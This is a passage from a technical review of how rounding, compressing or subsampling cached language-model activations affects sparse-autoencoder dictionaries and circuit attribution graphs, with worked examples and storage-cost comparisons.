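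Rounding errors matter most when researchers read latents directly from the rounded cache, for example to find the text that activates each one. The examples with the highest activations should be the most reliable, because the errors are smallest relative to their values. Weak activations are less reliable, and some may come entirely from rounding.

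## Do circuit claims survive rounded activations?

A rounded cache affects a circuit claim mainly through the dictionary trained on it, because researchers usually compute the circuit from fresh activations. No published work seems to compare circuits from dictionaries trained on rounded and unrounded copies of the same data. The closest evidence is a set of graphs whose dictionary was probably trained on an 8-bit cache, and experiments that lowered precision inside a running model.

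### Building an attribution graph

To build a graph, *Circuit Tracing* runs the model on a prompt, then rewrites each MLP's output at each token as the CLT's reconstruction plus an error term, which is whatever the reconstruction missed. Because the connections between latents are linear once attention and normalisation are fixed, a source latent s contributes to a target latent t the amount

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_sℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

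Here a_s is the activation of s, d_sℓ is the vector that s adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from layer ℓ to the layer where t reads it, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. If a_s is 1.2 and the sum is 0.5, the contribution is 0.6.

Apart from a constant, a latent's encoder value is the sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes, which hold the error terms. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so its value can't be traced to anything earlier in the graph.

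Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths ran from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for their first letters, then to latents that promote "DAG".

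In the last step, researchers change a latent in the running model and check whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. In *Circuit Tracing*, the responses generally matched the predictions, with some deviations. Matching the model's original output would not be evidence for the graph, because the error terms guarantee a match however poor the dictionary is.

### Where a rounded cache enters

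Rounding alters the data used to learn the CLT's encoder directions, decoder directions and thresholds. The activations and error terms in the graph come from a new run of the model, so they contain no storage error. Rounding also affects the latents' labels if researchers write them using examples read from the rounded cache.

If the dictionary fails to learn a concept that the model uses on a prompt, that concept's contribution appears in an error node or under a different latent.

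### One lost latent, step by step

For example, a JumpReLU latent might have a threshold of 1.1 and a value of 1.2 on some prompt, and contribute 0.6 to a later latent whose encoder value is 3.0. If training the dictionary on a rounded cache raised that threshold to 1.3 and changed nothing else in the dictionary, the first latent would stay off.

The target's encoder value is still 3.0, because the model's activations are the same. The missing 0.6 moves to the error node, unless a neighbouring latent with a similar direction switches on and takes over most of it. A simple pruning rule keeps the largest contributions until they reach 80% of the total:

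| Contribution to the target | Original dictionary | Error node takes over | Neighbour takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Weak latent | 0.6 | – | – |
| Latent C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbouring latent | – | – | 0.55 |
| Error node | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| *Kept after pruning* | *A, weak latent, C* | *A, error node* | *A, neighbour, C* |

When the error node takes over, latent C also drops out of the graph, although its contribution hasn't changed. When the neighbour takes over, the graph keeps its shape and only one node's label changes, so the change is harder to notice.

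Explained variance would reveal neither. If the activations have an average squared length of 2,304, losing this latent adds about 1.44, or 0.06% of that average, to the squared error on each token where it should fire. If it should fire on one token in 10,000, overall explained variance falls by about 0.000006 percentage points.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of active latents (L0) can each preserve some linear readout better than the other. A later latent's encoder is a linear readout, so matching L0 as well as squared error doesn't guarantee that both reconstructions preserve its input equally well.

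The example also depends on the 80% cutoff. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by the share of pruning settings in which it survives. With cutoffs of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the weak latent's edge in the original graph would score 0.75 and latent C's only 0.25. Latent C's place in the circuit was already doubtful before rounding, so its disappearance would be poor evidence that rounding did damage.

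### Close calls in real dictionaries

Many latents in real dictionaries have activations close to the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Setting one latent to zero in the earlier layer changed which latents were active in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and reducing it by 10% did so in 19% to 25%.

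When the TopK selection changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent's activation rises smoothly from zero, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. Circuits built from TopK latents are therefore probably more sensitive to small changes in the dictionary than those built from ReLU latents.

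A standard attribution graph keeps the set of active latents fixed, so it misses latents that switch on or off. For one Pythia-70M pair, its predictions of the effect of setting a latent to zero had a median error of 74% of the true change. Reselecting the active latents after adding the predicted changes cut the median error to 12%. Rounding is therefore only one possible cause when an intervention on a dictionary trained on rounded data doesn't match the graph.

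Latents switching on or off seems to affect the description of the model more than the model itself. On a subject–verb agreement task, the improved graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the standard one. The latents that switched added up to a larger change than occurred in the model's activation.

Graphs also differ between training seeds. When a graph from one SAE was transferred to another trained with a different seed, much of it was lost, and the lost part involved latents just below the cutoff. Any test of rounded caches would need to use this variation between seeds as a baseline for graphs as well as latents.

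### The scores of CLT-Forge's graphs

Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels entirely through latents. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

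The Llama dictionary was almost certainly trained on an int8 cache. The paper gives the reduced size of that run's cache as an example of how much space int8 and compression save, though it doesn't state outright that training used the compressed copy. It doesn't give the storage format for GPT-2.

Neither model has a matched full-precision run, so we can't tell from the scores whether rounding made the graphs worse. Comparing the two models wouldn't help, even if the GPT-2 cache was unrounded, because the GPT-2 CLT had 24,576 latents per layer with an average of 10 active, while the Llama CLT had 65,536 with an average of 22.5 active. The paper also gives only one approximate pair of scores for both models.

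Rounding errors in the test data can distort explained variance measured on a cache, but not these scores, because the software runs the model afresh on each prompt. The scores show that a CLT probably trained on 8-bit data can still account for most of the influence in a graph.

They can't show that the latents are the right ones. In the example above, completeness at the target latent falls from 90% to 70% when the error node takes over, but only to 88% when the neighbour does. Even the larger fall could be hard to see when averaged over the hundreds of nodes in a graph.

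Good reconstruction also does not guarantee a good replacement score. Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for that score, and when they tried to optimise the score directly, they got unstable and noisy results.

### Circuit discovery in 8 bits

Rounding does far more harm when it happens inside the model during the search for a circuit. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *PAHQ* (2025) using ACDC, which examines the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For each connection, ACDC swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if the output barely changes. It does not use sparse dictionaries.

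Each circuit's score is the probability that a true connection ranks above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task where GPT-2 must identify who receives something, ACDC scored 0.98 in 32-bit precision and 0.53 with all weights and activations in an 8-bit floating-point format. On a task about Python documentation, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.47.

Activation patching depends on small differences between two runs, which 8-bit arithmetic loses. In the 8-bit E4M3 format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If a coordinate of the residual stream is 8 and a head adds 0.3, the result rounds back to 8. Replacing the head's output with a corrupted one that adds 0.1 also gives 8, so the head appears to have no effect.

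PAHQ keeps the head under examination in 32 bits and the other heads in 8. This restored the scores to 0.96 and 0.89, and cut the running time on GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21. But PAHQ also runs everything outside attention in bfloat16, whereas the failed version used 8 bits throughout, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the 32-bit head.

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of bits used for the less important parts, the score was 0.96 at 16 bits, 0.93 at 8 and 0.61 at 4. These results are a reason not to compute the differences between clean and corrupted prompts from a rounded cache, where two slightly different activations can have identical codes. They don't show how a dictionary trained on an 8-bit cache would perform, because the graph for such a dictionary comes from an unrounded run.

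### When float32 was not precise enough

Even 32-bit arithmetic can be too coarse for very small effects. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) tested explanations based on SAE latents by removing the latents from the model and measuring how much worse it predicted text. The control was an edit that changed the activation as similarly as possible while preserving those latents.

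The paper reports a software check that ran the same Pythia-410M test on eight documents in float32 and float64. The two runs differed in 56 recorded quantities, which showed that the check could detect a difference in precision. After a code change, the float64 results matched the earlier ones exactly. No conclusion depended on the differences between the float32 and float64 runs.

Precision did change a verdict elsewhere in the paper. The main test used gradients to predict the effects of small edits, so each run could proceed only if six such predictions were accurate. In Pythia's float32 run, one prediction failed this check because the actual change was 1.28 times the predicted one. The run stopped there, and under the rules set in advance the verdict was "does not replicate".

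Angdembay then repeated the six checks in float64 and found ratios between 1.000 and 1.023. In float32, the ratios ranged from −1.28 to 2.26 as the edits became smaller. The predicted changes in loss were 0.00003 to 0.00087, small enough for rounding noise in the forward pass to distort them. The full float64 rerun replicated the main result. Angdembay reports both verdicts because the rerun was planned only after the first failure.

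The conclusion changed, but not because the float32 run measured the main effect and found it absent. A similar test on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, succeeded in float32. The issue is the arithmetic used during an intervention, so storing the training activations more precisely wouldn't have helped.

The choice of control edit affected the results more than precision did. Which edit counts as most similar depends on how much weight each coordinate gets. In 33 of 34 language-model runs, a modest change to these weights, chosen to weaken the result, removed at least 58% of the measured effect. Random changes of the same size usually left most of the effect intact. Two teams using the same dictionary and precision could therefore reach different circuit claims.

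### Which attention heads carry the damage

Sathyanarayanan and Xu used the same kind of patching to find where rounding damage passes through a model. They rounded the inputs of every linear layer in three running models to 4 bits, after a rotation that spread out the outliers. They then restored the 30 most important attention heads to their full-precision outputs and measured

share recovered = (ℓ_restored − ℓ_rounded) / (ℓ_original − ℓ_rounded)

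where ℓ is the average log-probability of the correct answer in the key–value retrieval test. They did the same with Gaussian noise of the same size in place of the rounding error.

| Model | Attention heads | Recovered, rounding error | Recovered, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 71% | −8% |

In two of the three models, rounding error and noise caused most of their damage through the same few dozen heads. In Qwen3-4B, restoring those heads didn't reduce the damage from noise, though the uncertainty was large (−51% to 20%). If rounding behaves like noise, a patching study should usually find the same heads with rounding as with any other disturbance of that size.

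Of the top 12 retrieval heads, at most two per model helped when restored alone, and none of the 122 to 130 connections between them did. For copying, 7 to 11 of the top 12 heads helped individually. A researcher who tested the retrieval connections one by one could conclude that there was no circuit, even though 30 heads together accounted for most of the damage.

The measure became harder to interpret when the rounding error was less like noise. With 6-bit rounding and no rotation, restoring the top 30 heads in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 178% of the gap, so the partly repaired model gave the correct answers a higher probability than the original did. All these tests rounded activations at run time and were used to locate heads rather than latents.

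### Is an SAE's own error worse than noise?

Rounding error may matter to a circuit even though it is usually much smaller than the SAE's own error. An early argument for this was that an error's size is a poor measure of its harm. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If SAE errors are unusually harmful, a slight change in them during training could matter more than explained variance suggests.

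Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random directions. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is more sensitive to those. They built a more realistic baseline by taking the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

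At layer 6, most of the SAEs tested changed the predictions about as much as that baseline did. The gap varied considerably between layers, so *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) slightly overstates the result when it summarises the reply as making the effect disappear. The same paper found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector, so the error is far from random, even if it is no more harmful than other realistic changes.

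Fine integer rounding adds about the same variance to every coordinate, so it resembles the random directions in Gurnee's comparison. Errors in random directions are milder than SAE errors of the same size, so comparing sizes probably overstates the effect of rounding relative to the SAE's own error.

Coarse rounding may be different. Lee and Heimersheim found that subtracting part of the original activation affects the output more than other changes of equal length. Deadzone error does this by setting every small coordinate to zero. Their experiment didn't include rounding, but the result fits the extra damage that deadzone error caused in copying tests.

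## How can storage be cut with less loss?

Rounding to 8 bits halves the size of a bfloat16 cache, but other methods can save more space or distort the activations less. Researchers can store fewer activations and train on each one many times. They can also compress the file without changing any number in it, round more carefully, or skip the cache and compute activations during training. The table compares these methods with a bfloat16 cache that holds a separate activation for every training token.

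| Method | Size of the file | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache, replayed | 8 to 64 times smaller in the main test | Too few examples of rare features |
| Lossless coding | Usually 1.3 to 1.5 times smaller | None to the data, but reading takes more computation |
| int8, one scale per token | About 2 times smaller | Large values wipe out small ones in the same vector |
| int8, outlier coordinates in 16 bits | About 2 times smaller | Outliers may appear in other coordinates |
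| int8 after a full rotation | About 2 times smaller | Very large outliers still widen the step |
| int4 after a full rotation | Almost 4 times smaller | Error of at least 2% of the squared length |
| No cache | No file | Each new training run must run the model again |

### Storing fewer activations

An SAE that trains on 1.28 billion tokens doesn't need 1.28 billion different activations. Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using four dictionary sizes (about 16,000 to 128,000 latents) and three training lengths (128 million to 1.28 billion tokens). For each combination, they tried eight cache sizes, from 1/128 of the training length up to the full length. They replayed the smaller caches until each SAE reached its full training length.

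Explained variance rose steeply with cache size and then levelled off. For each combination, the chosen cache was the smallest that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. In the longest runs, this was 20 million activations for the smallest dictionary and 160 million for the largest. In bfloat16, these caches take 153 GiB and 1.19 TiB, while the full cache would take 9.54 TiB. Storing the full cache in int8 would still take 4.8 TiB.

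In those runs, doubling the dictionary size doubled the cache size needed. Once a run was long enough, training for longer hardly changed that size, so replay saves the most storage when a small dictionary trains for a long time.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repetition with an effective number of activations,

N_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of different activations, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly further passes lose their value. Explained variance then follows

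explained variance = 0.760 − A · D^(−0.486) − B · N_eff^(−0.477)

where D is the dictionary size and A and B are fitted constants. Larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition. The fitted R* is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so reading 20 million activations 64 times is worth about 465 million fresh ones for the smallest dictionary but only 180 million for the largest.

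Explained variance also levelled off at an early and a late layer, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The number of activations needed depends somewhat on the text. With 640 million training tokens, a dictionary of 32,000 latents needed 40 million activations from Python code and 80 million from mathematical text.

The saving depends on the tolerance. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the cache needed for three of the four dictionary sizes at 640 million training tokens. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

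### What a small cache can miss

Replay can't teach a dictionary a feature that never occurs in the cache. If a feature occurs on a share p of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that a cache of U activations contains no example is

(1 − p)^U

A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have about 128 examples in the full cache of 1.28 billion tokens. In a cache of 20 million, it would have two on average, with a 14% chance of none. The actual chance of none is probably higher, because many features cluster in a few documents.

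Explained variance is a poor measure of such losses. In the earlier circuit example, losing a weak latent that should fire on one token in 10,000 reduced explained variance by 0.000006 percentage points. A dictionary could lose about 80,000 latents like that and stay within the tolerance of 0.005 (0.5 percentage points).

Koriagin and colleagues also ran several interpretability tests. Probing accuracy barely changed with cache size. For two of the three dictionary sizes tested, scores for automatically written descriptions of latents came close to their best only at 160 million activations, although the gains beyond the recommended 40 and 80 million were small. These tests measure how useful the latents are, but not whether a smaller cache produces the same ones.

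In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared the latents of SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with those of SAEs trained on 500 million. They used four SAE designs and activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and a single latent could identify a given concept about as accurately.

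The latents were much less alike. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma trained on 5 million activations shared 2% of its latents with the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. The share rose to 17% with 25 million activations and 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47% for the same amounts of data.

Many latents were recognisable before they met this strict rule. With 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder comparisons gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the partners' directions usually weren't close enough for the latents to count as shared.

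Some of the difference may come from shorter training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which would give the 5-million-token SAE about 2,400 updates, against 244,000 for the reference. But they also write that every budget had the same number of training steps, which can't be true if each activation was used only once. If the smaller runs were shorter, training them on the same data more than once might recover some of the missing latents.

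It's also unclear how much overlap to expect. The 29% is just below the 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between SAEs trained with different seeds. But the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared probably started from the same weights, which would increase their overlap. Two of the three matched pairs they give as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance.

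Storing fewer activations also means choosing which ones to keep. Ghosh and colleagues selected for variety by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. This favoured long vectors, and at 5 million activations the average length was 29% higher than in the full data. The resulting SAEs reconstructed less well than SAEs trained on a random sample, though their latents usually got better scores for automatic descriptions. Random sampling is safer for a general-purpose cache because it keeps common and rare activations in their original proportions.

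Int8 saves less space than replay, but it may be better for rare features. In the earlier example with an outlier of 60, rounding increased the noise around each latent by about 2%. A cache can hold 40 million int8 activations in the space of 20 million bfloat16 ones, which doubles the number of examples of every feature and cuts the chance of missing the one-in-10-million feature from 14% to 2%. With an outlier of 600, the bfloat16 cache would be better, because int8 would erase most of each vector. These are calculations, and a direct test would require training dictionaries on two caches of equal file size.

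### Compressing without any loss

A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent can take 256 values, but a typical set of activations uses only a few of them. If the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, more than 85% have magnitudes between 0.125 and 2, which requires only four exponents. An entropy coder saves space by giving these common exponents short codes.

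Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculate that such a number contains about 10.5 bits of information, about 2.5 of them in the exponent. The sign and fraction are almost random and hardly compress, so lossless coding can shrink this kind of data by a factor of only about 1.5.

Tests on model weights come close to this limit. Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *ZipNN*, compressed the bfloat16 weights of a Llama-3.1 model to 66% of their original size. The exponents shrank to a third of their size, and the rest did not shrink. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, cut the memory needed for Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 GB, and the model's outputs stayed bit-for-bit identical.

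The choice of compressor makes a large difference. The general-purpose compressor zstd reduced the same Llama weights to 78% of their original size. LZ4 saved nothing because it only replaces repeated sequences, which are rare in the weights. Hershcovitch and colleagues got their better result by storing all the exponents in a separate stream and using Huffman coding, a standard form of entropy coding.

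Activations seem to compress a little less than weights. *LEXI* (2026) reports a compression factor of 1.39 for the activations and stored internal states of a small Jamba model, compared with 1.47 for its weights. In Nemotron-H-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that activation exponents carried between 0.63 and 3.91 bits, depending on their location in the model. Adding the eight bits for the sign and fraction gives a compression factor of 1.3 to 1.9. The highest factor is for a hidden layer inside the MLP, where 93% of the values were exactly zero.

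Float16 has only five exponent bits, so there is less to compress. Hershcovitch and colleagues reduced ordinary float16 weights to about 85% of their original size. The best way to split the numbers may also differ. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) reports that, for float16 activations from LLaMA-13B, separating the high byte from the low byte revealed more redundancy than separating the exponent.

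Lossless compression saves the most when a bfloat16 model's activations are stored as float32, because the last 16 bits of every number are then zero and take up almost no space after compression. The float32 weights of T5, an older Google language model, show the same pattern, and Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed them to 34% of their original size.

Lossless coding also handles outliers well, because an outlier needs a longer code for its own exponent but doesn't affect the accuracy of any other stored number. The method is easy to combine with replay. At a compression factor of 1.39, the 1.19 TiB cache for the largest dictionary would shrink to about 0.86 TiB.

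Decompression needn't slow down training. Hershcovitch and colleagues decompressed the Llama weights at 1.65 GB per second on a single core of a laptop chip and reached 80 GB per second on a large server. The Gemma Scope training run described earlier needed about 1.2 GiB per second for one SAE in float32 and would have needed half that in bfloat16.

Goodfire's cache from Kimi K2 Thinking may be an example of lossless coding. The model's own page, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives its width as 7,168, so 3 billion activations in plain bfloat16 would take

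3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 ≈ 43 trillion bytes

or 43 TB. The compressed file took about 33 TB, which is 77% of that size, or 12.3 bits per number. Goodfire's post doesn't name the compression method. The ratio is almost the same as zstd's on bfloat16 weights, whereas int8 would have needed only 21.5 TB even before compression. An ordinary lossless compressor therefore seems the most likely explanation, although the file size alone can't rule out some rounding.

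### Keeping outliers in 16 bits

If a cache has to be smaller than lossless coding allows, careful rounding can avoid most of the damage. When a separate scale for each token or block isn't enough, one remedy is to store the outlier coordinates on their own in 16 bits.

In the earlier example of 2,304 coordinates and an outlier of 600, int8 rounding destroyed 94% of the squared length of the ordinary coordinates. Storing the outlier separately reduces the rounding step from 4.7 to 0.03 and the error to 0.007%. This takes eight extra bits per token, or about 0.003 bits per number.

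Storing outlier coordinates at higher precision than the rest takes little extra space because outliers tend to stay in the same few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, storing the ten outlier dimensions and the two coordinates with massive activations in 16 bits would add about 0.02 bits per number. *LLM.int8()* uses a similar split for matrix multiplication when running a model.

Before it writes the file, the program must find these coordinates using a sample that includes first tokens and punctuation. If it misses one, using a separate scale for each token at least confines the damage to the tokens where that coordinate is large.

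### Rotating before rounding

Another remedy is to rotate each activation before rounding it and reverse the rotation after reading the file:

x̃ = Hᵀ q(Hx)

Here H is a rotation matrix, q rounds to the grid, and Hᵀ reverses the rotation. Rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't magnify the rounding error.

A common choice for H is a Hadamard matrix, which makes each new coordinate a sum of all n old ones, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by √n. With n = 4, for example, the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4). The length is the same, but the largest value is half as big.

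With 2,304 coordinates, √n is 48, so an outlier of 600 adds or subtracts 600/48 = 12.5 in every coordinate. The ordinary coordinates still contribute values with a standard deviation of about 1, so the largest value falls from 600 to about 16. This reduces the int8 step from 4.7 to 0.13, and the error from 94% to 0.13% of the ordinary coordinates' squared length.

Storing the outlier separately works even better in this example, especially at 4 bits, where the error is about 2% compared with 44% after rotation. Rotation spreads the outlier out, but the grid still has to cover it. However, rotation works without knowing where the outliers are, which helps when there are many or when they move around.

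Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the effect of rotation on the inputs of linear layers in five models. Without rotation, the average crest factors ranged from 7.5 to 47.2. After a full rotation, they were between 3.5 and 3.9, about what a bell curve would give. In the inputs to the MLP's last matrix multiplication, 4-bit rounding deleted at least 19% of the squared length without rotation and 0.5% after a full rotation.

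Rotation also helped in the residual stream, which many SAEs are trained on. With 3-bit rounding at one block, the models kept 0.1% of their copying accuracy without rotation and 98% with it. Rotation also raised their retrieval accuracy from zero to 69% of its original level. These results are for running models, but they suggest that a rotated cache would preserve much more of the information in each activation.

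Rotating in blocks is less effective. Some software can't build a Hadamard matrix for every width, so it cuts the vector into blocks and rotates each one separately. An outlier then spreads only across its own block, and the coordinates in that block remain larger than the rest. In Qwen3-4B, one MLP input has 9,728 coordinates, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated as 19 blocks of 512:

- After the block rotation, the crest factor was 7.0 and the 4-bit error was 8.0% of the squared length.
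- After a full rotation, the crest factor was 3.85 and the error was 2.5%.

The full-width matrix combines Hadamard matrices of widths 76 and 128. Rotating 8,192 vectors with it took 1.5 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, slightly less than with the block version. Rotation would therefore add little to the time it takes to train a dictionary.

Ten of the 42 popular open models checked have at least one width that causes this problem. In nine of them, it affects only hidden layers inside the MLP, which most current SAEs and transcoders don't use. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, whose residual stream is 5,376 coordinates wide.

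A rotated cache still needs a separate scale for each token, because rotation doesn't shorten long vectors. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is 2,622. Even if a rotation spread it evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would have a magnitude of at least 41. If the whole layer shared one int8 scale, each step would then be at least 0.32, which is larger than the median value before rotation, 0.2.

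### Training without a cache

Running the model while training the dictionary avoids storage error altogether. The dictionary can also train on new text at every step, which gives it more examples of rare features. Ghosh and colleagues did this by filling a temporary buffer with activations, drawing training batches from it, and refilling it with activations from new text. One drawback is that shuffling can only mix the activations that fit in the buffer.

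Whether this costs more than caching depends on how expensive the model is compared with the dictionary. For one training run, Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio of the compute needed without a cache to the compute needed with one as

N · (C_model + C_SAE) / (U · C_model + N · C_SAE)

where N is the number of training tokens, U is the number of stored activations, and the two C values are the costs per token of running the model and training the SAE. With 1.28 billion training tokens and a cache of 160 million, the ratio is 4.9 if the model costs ten times as much per token as the SAE. It's 1.8 if they cost the same, and only 1.09 if the model costs a tenth as much. The formula leaves out the time for writing and reading the file, which could easily outweigh a saving of 8%.

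A cache of activations saves no compute if a single dictionary trains on each activation only once. Training without a cache then uses fewer resources, as it does when several dictionaries with settings chosen in advance can train in parallel on the same stream of activations. Draye and colleagues also recommend training without a cache for quick experiments, though in their tests reading stored activations was faster than computing them.

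A cache also saves more computing time when the model runs less efficiently. Goodfire kept its Kimi K2 run to 480 GPU-hours by using software built for serving language models to many users. It estimates that a simpler approach would have taken closer to a week on the same 80 GPUs. At that speed, each further pass without a cache would have taken up to 13,000 GPU-hours.
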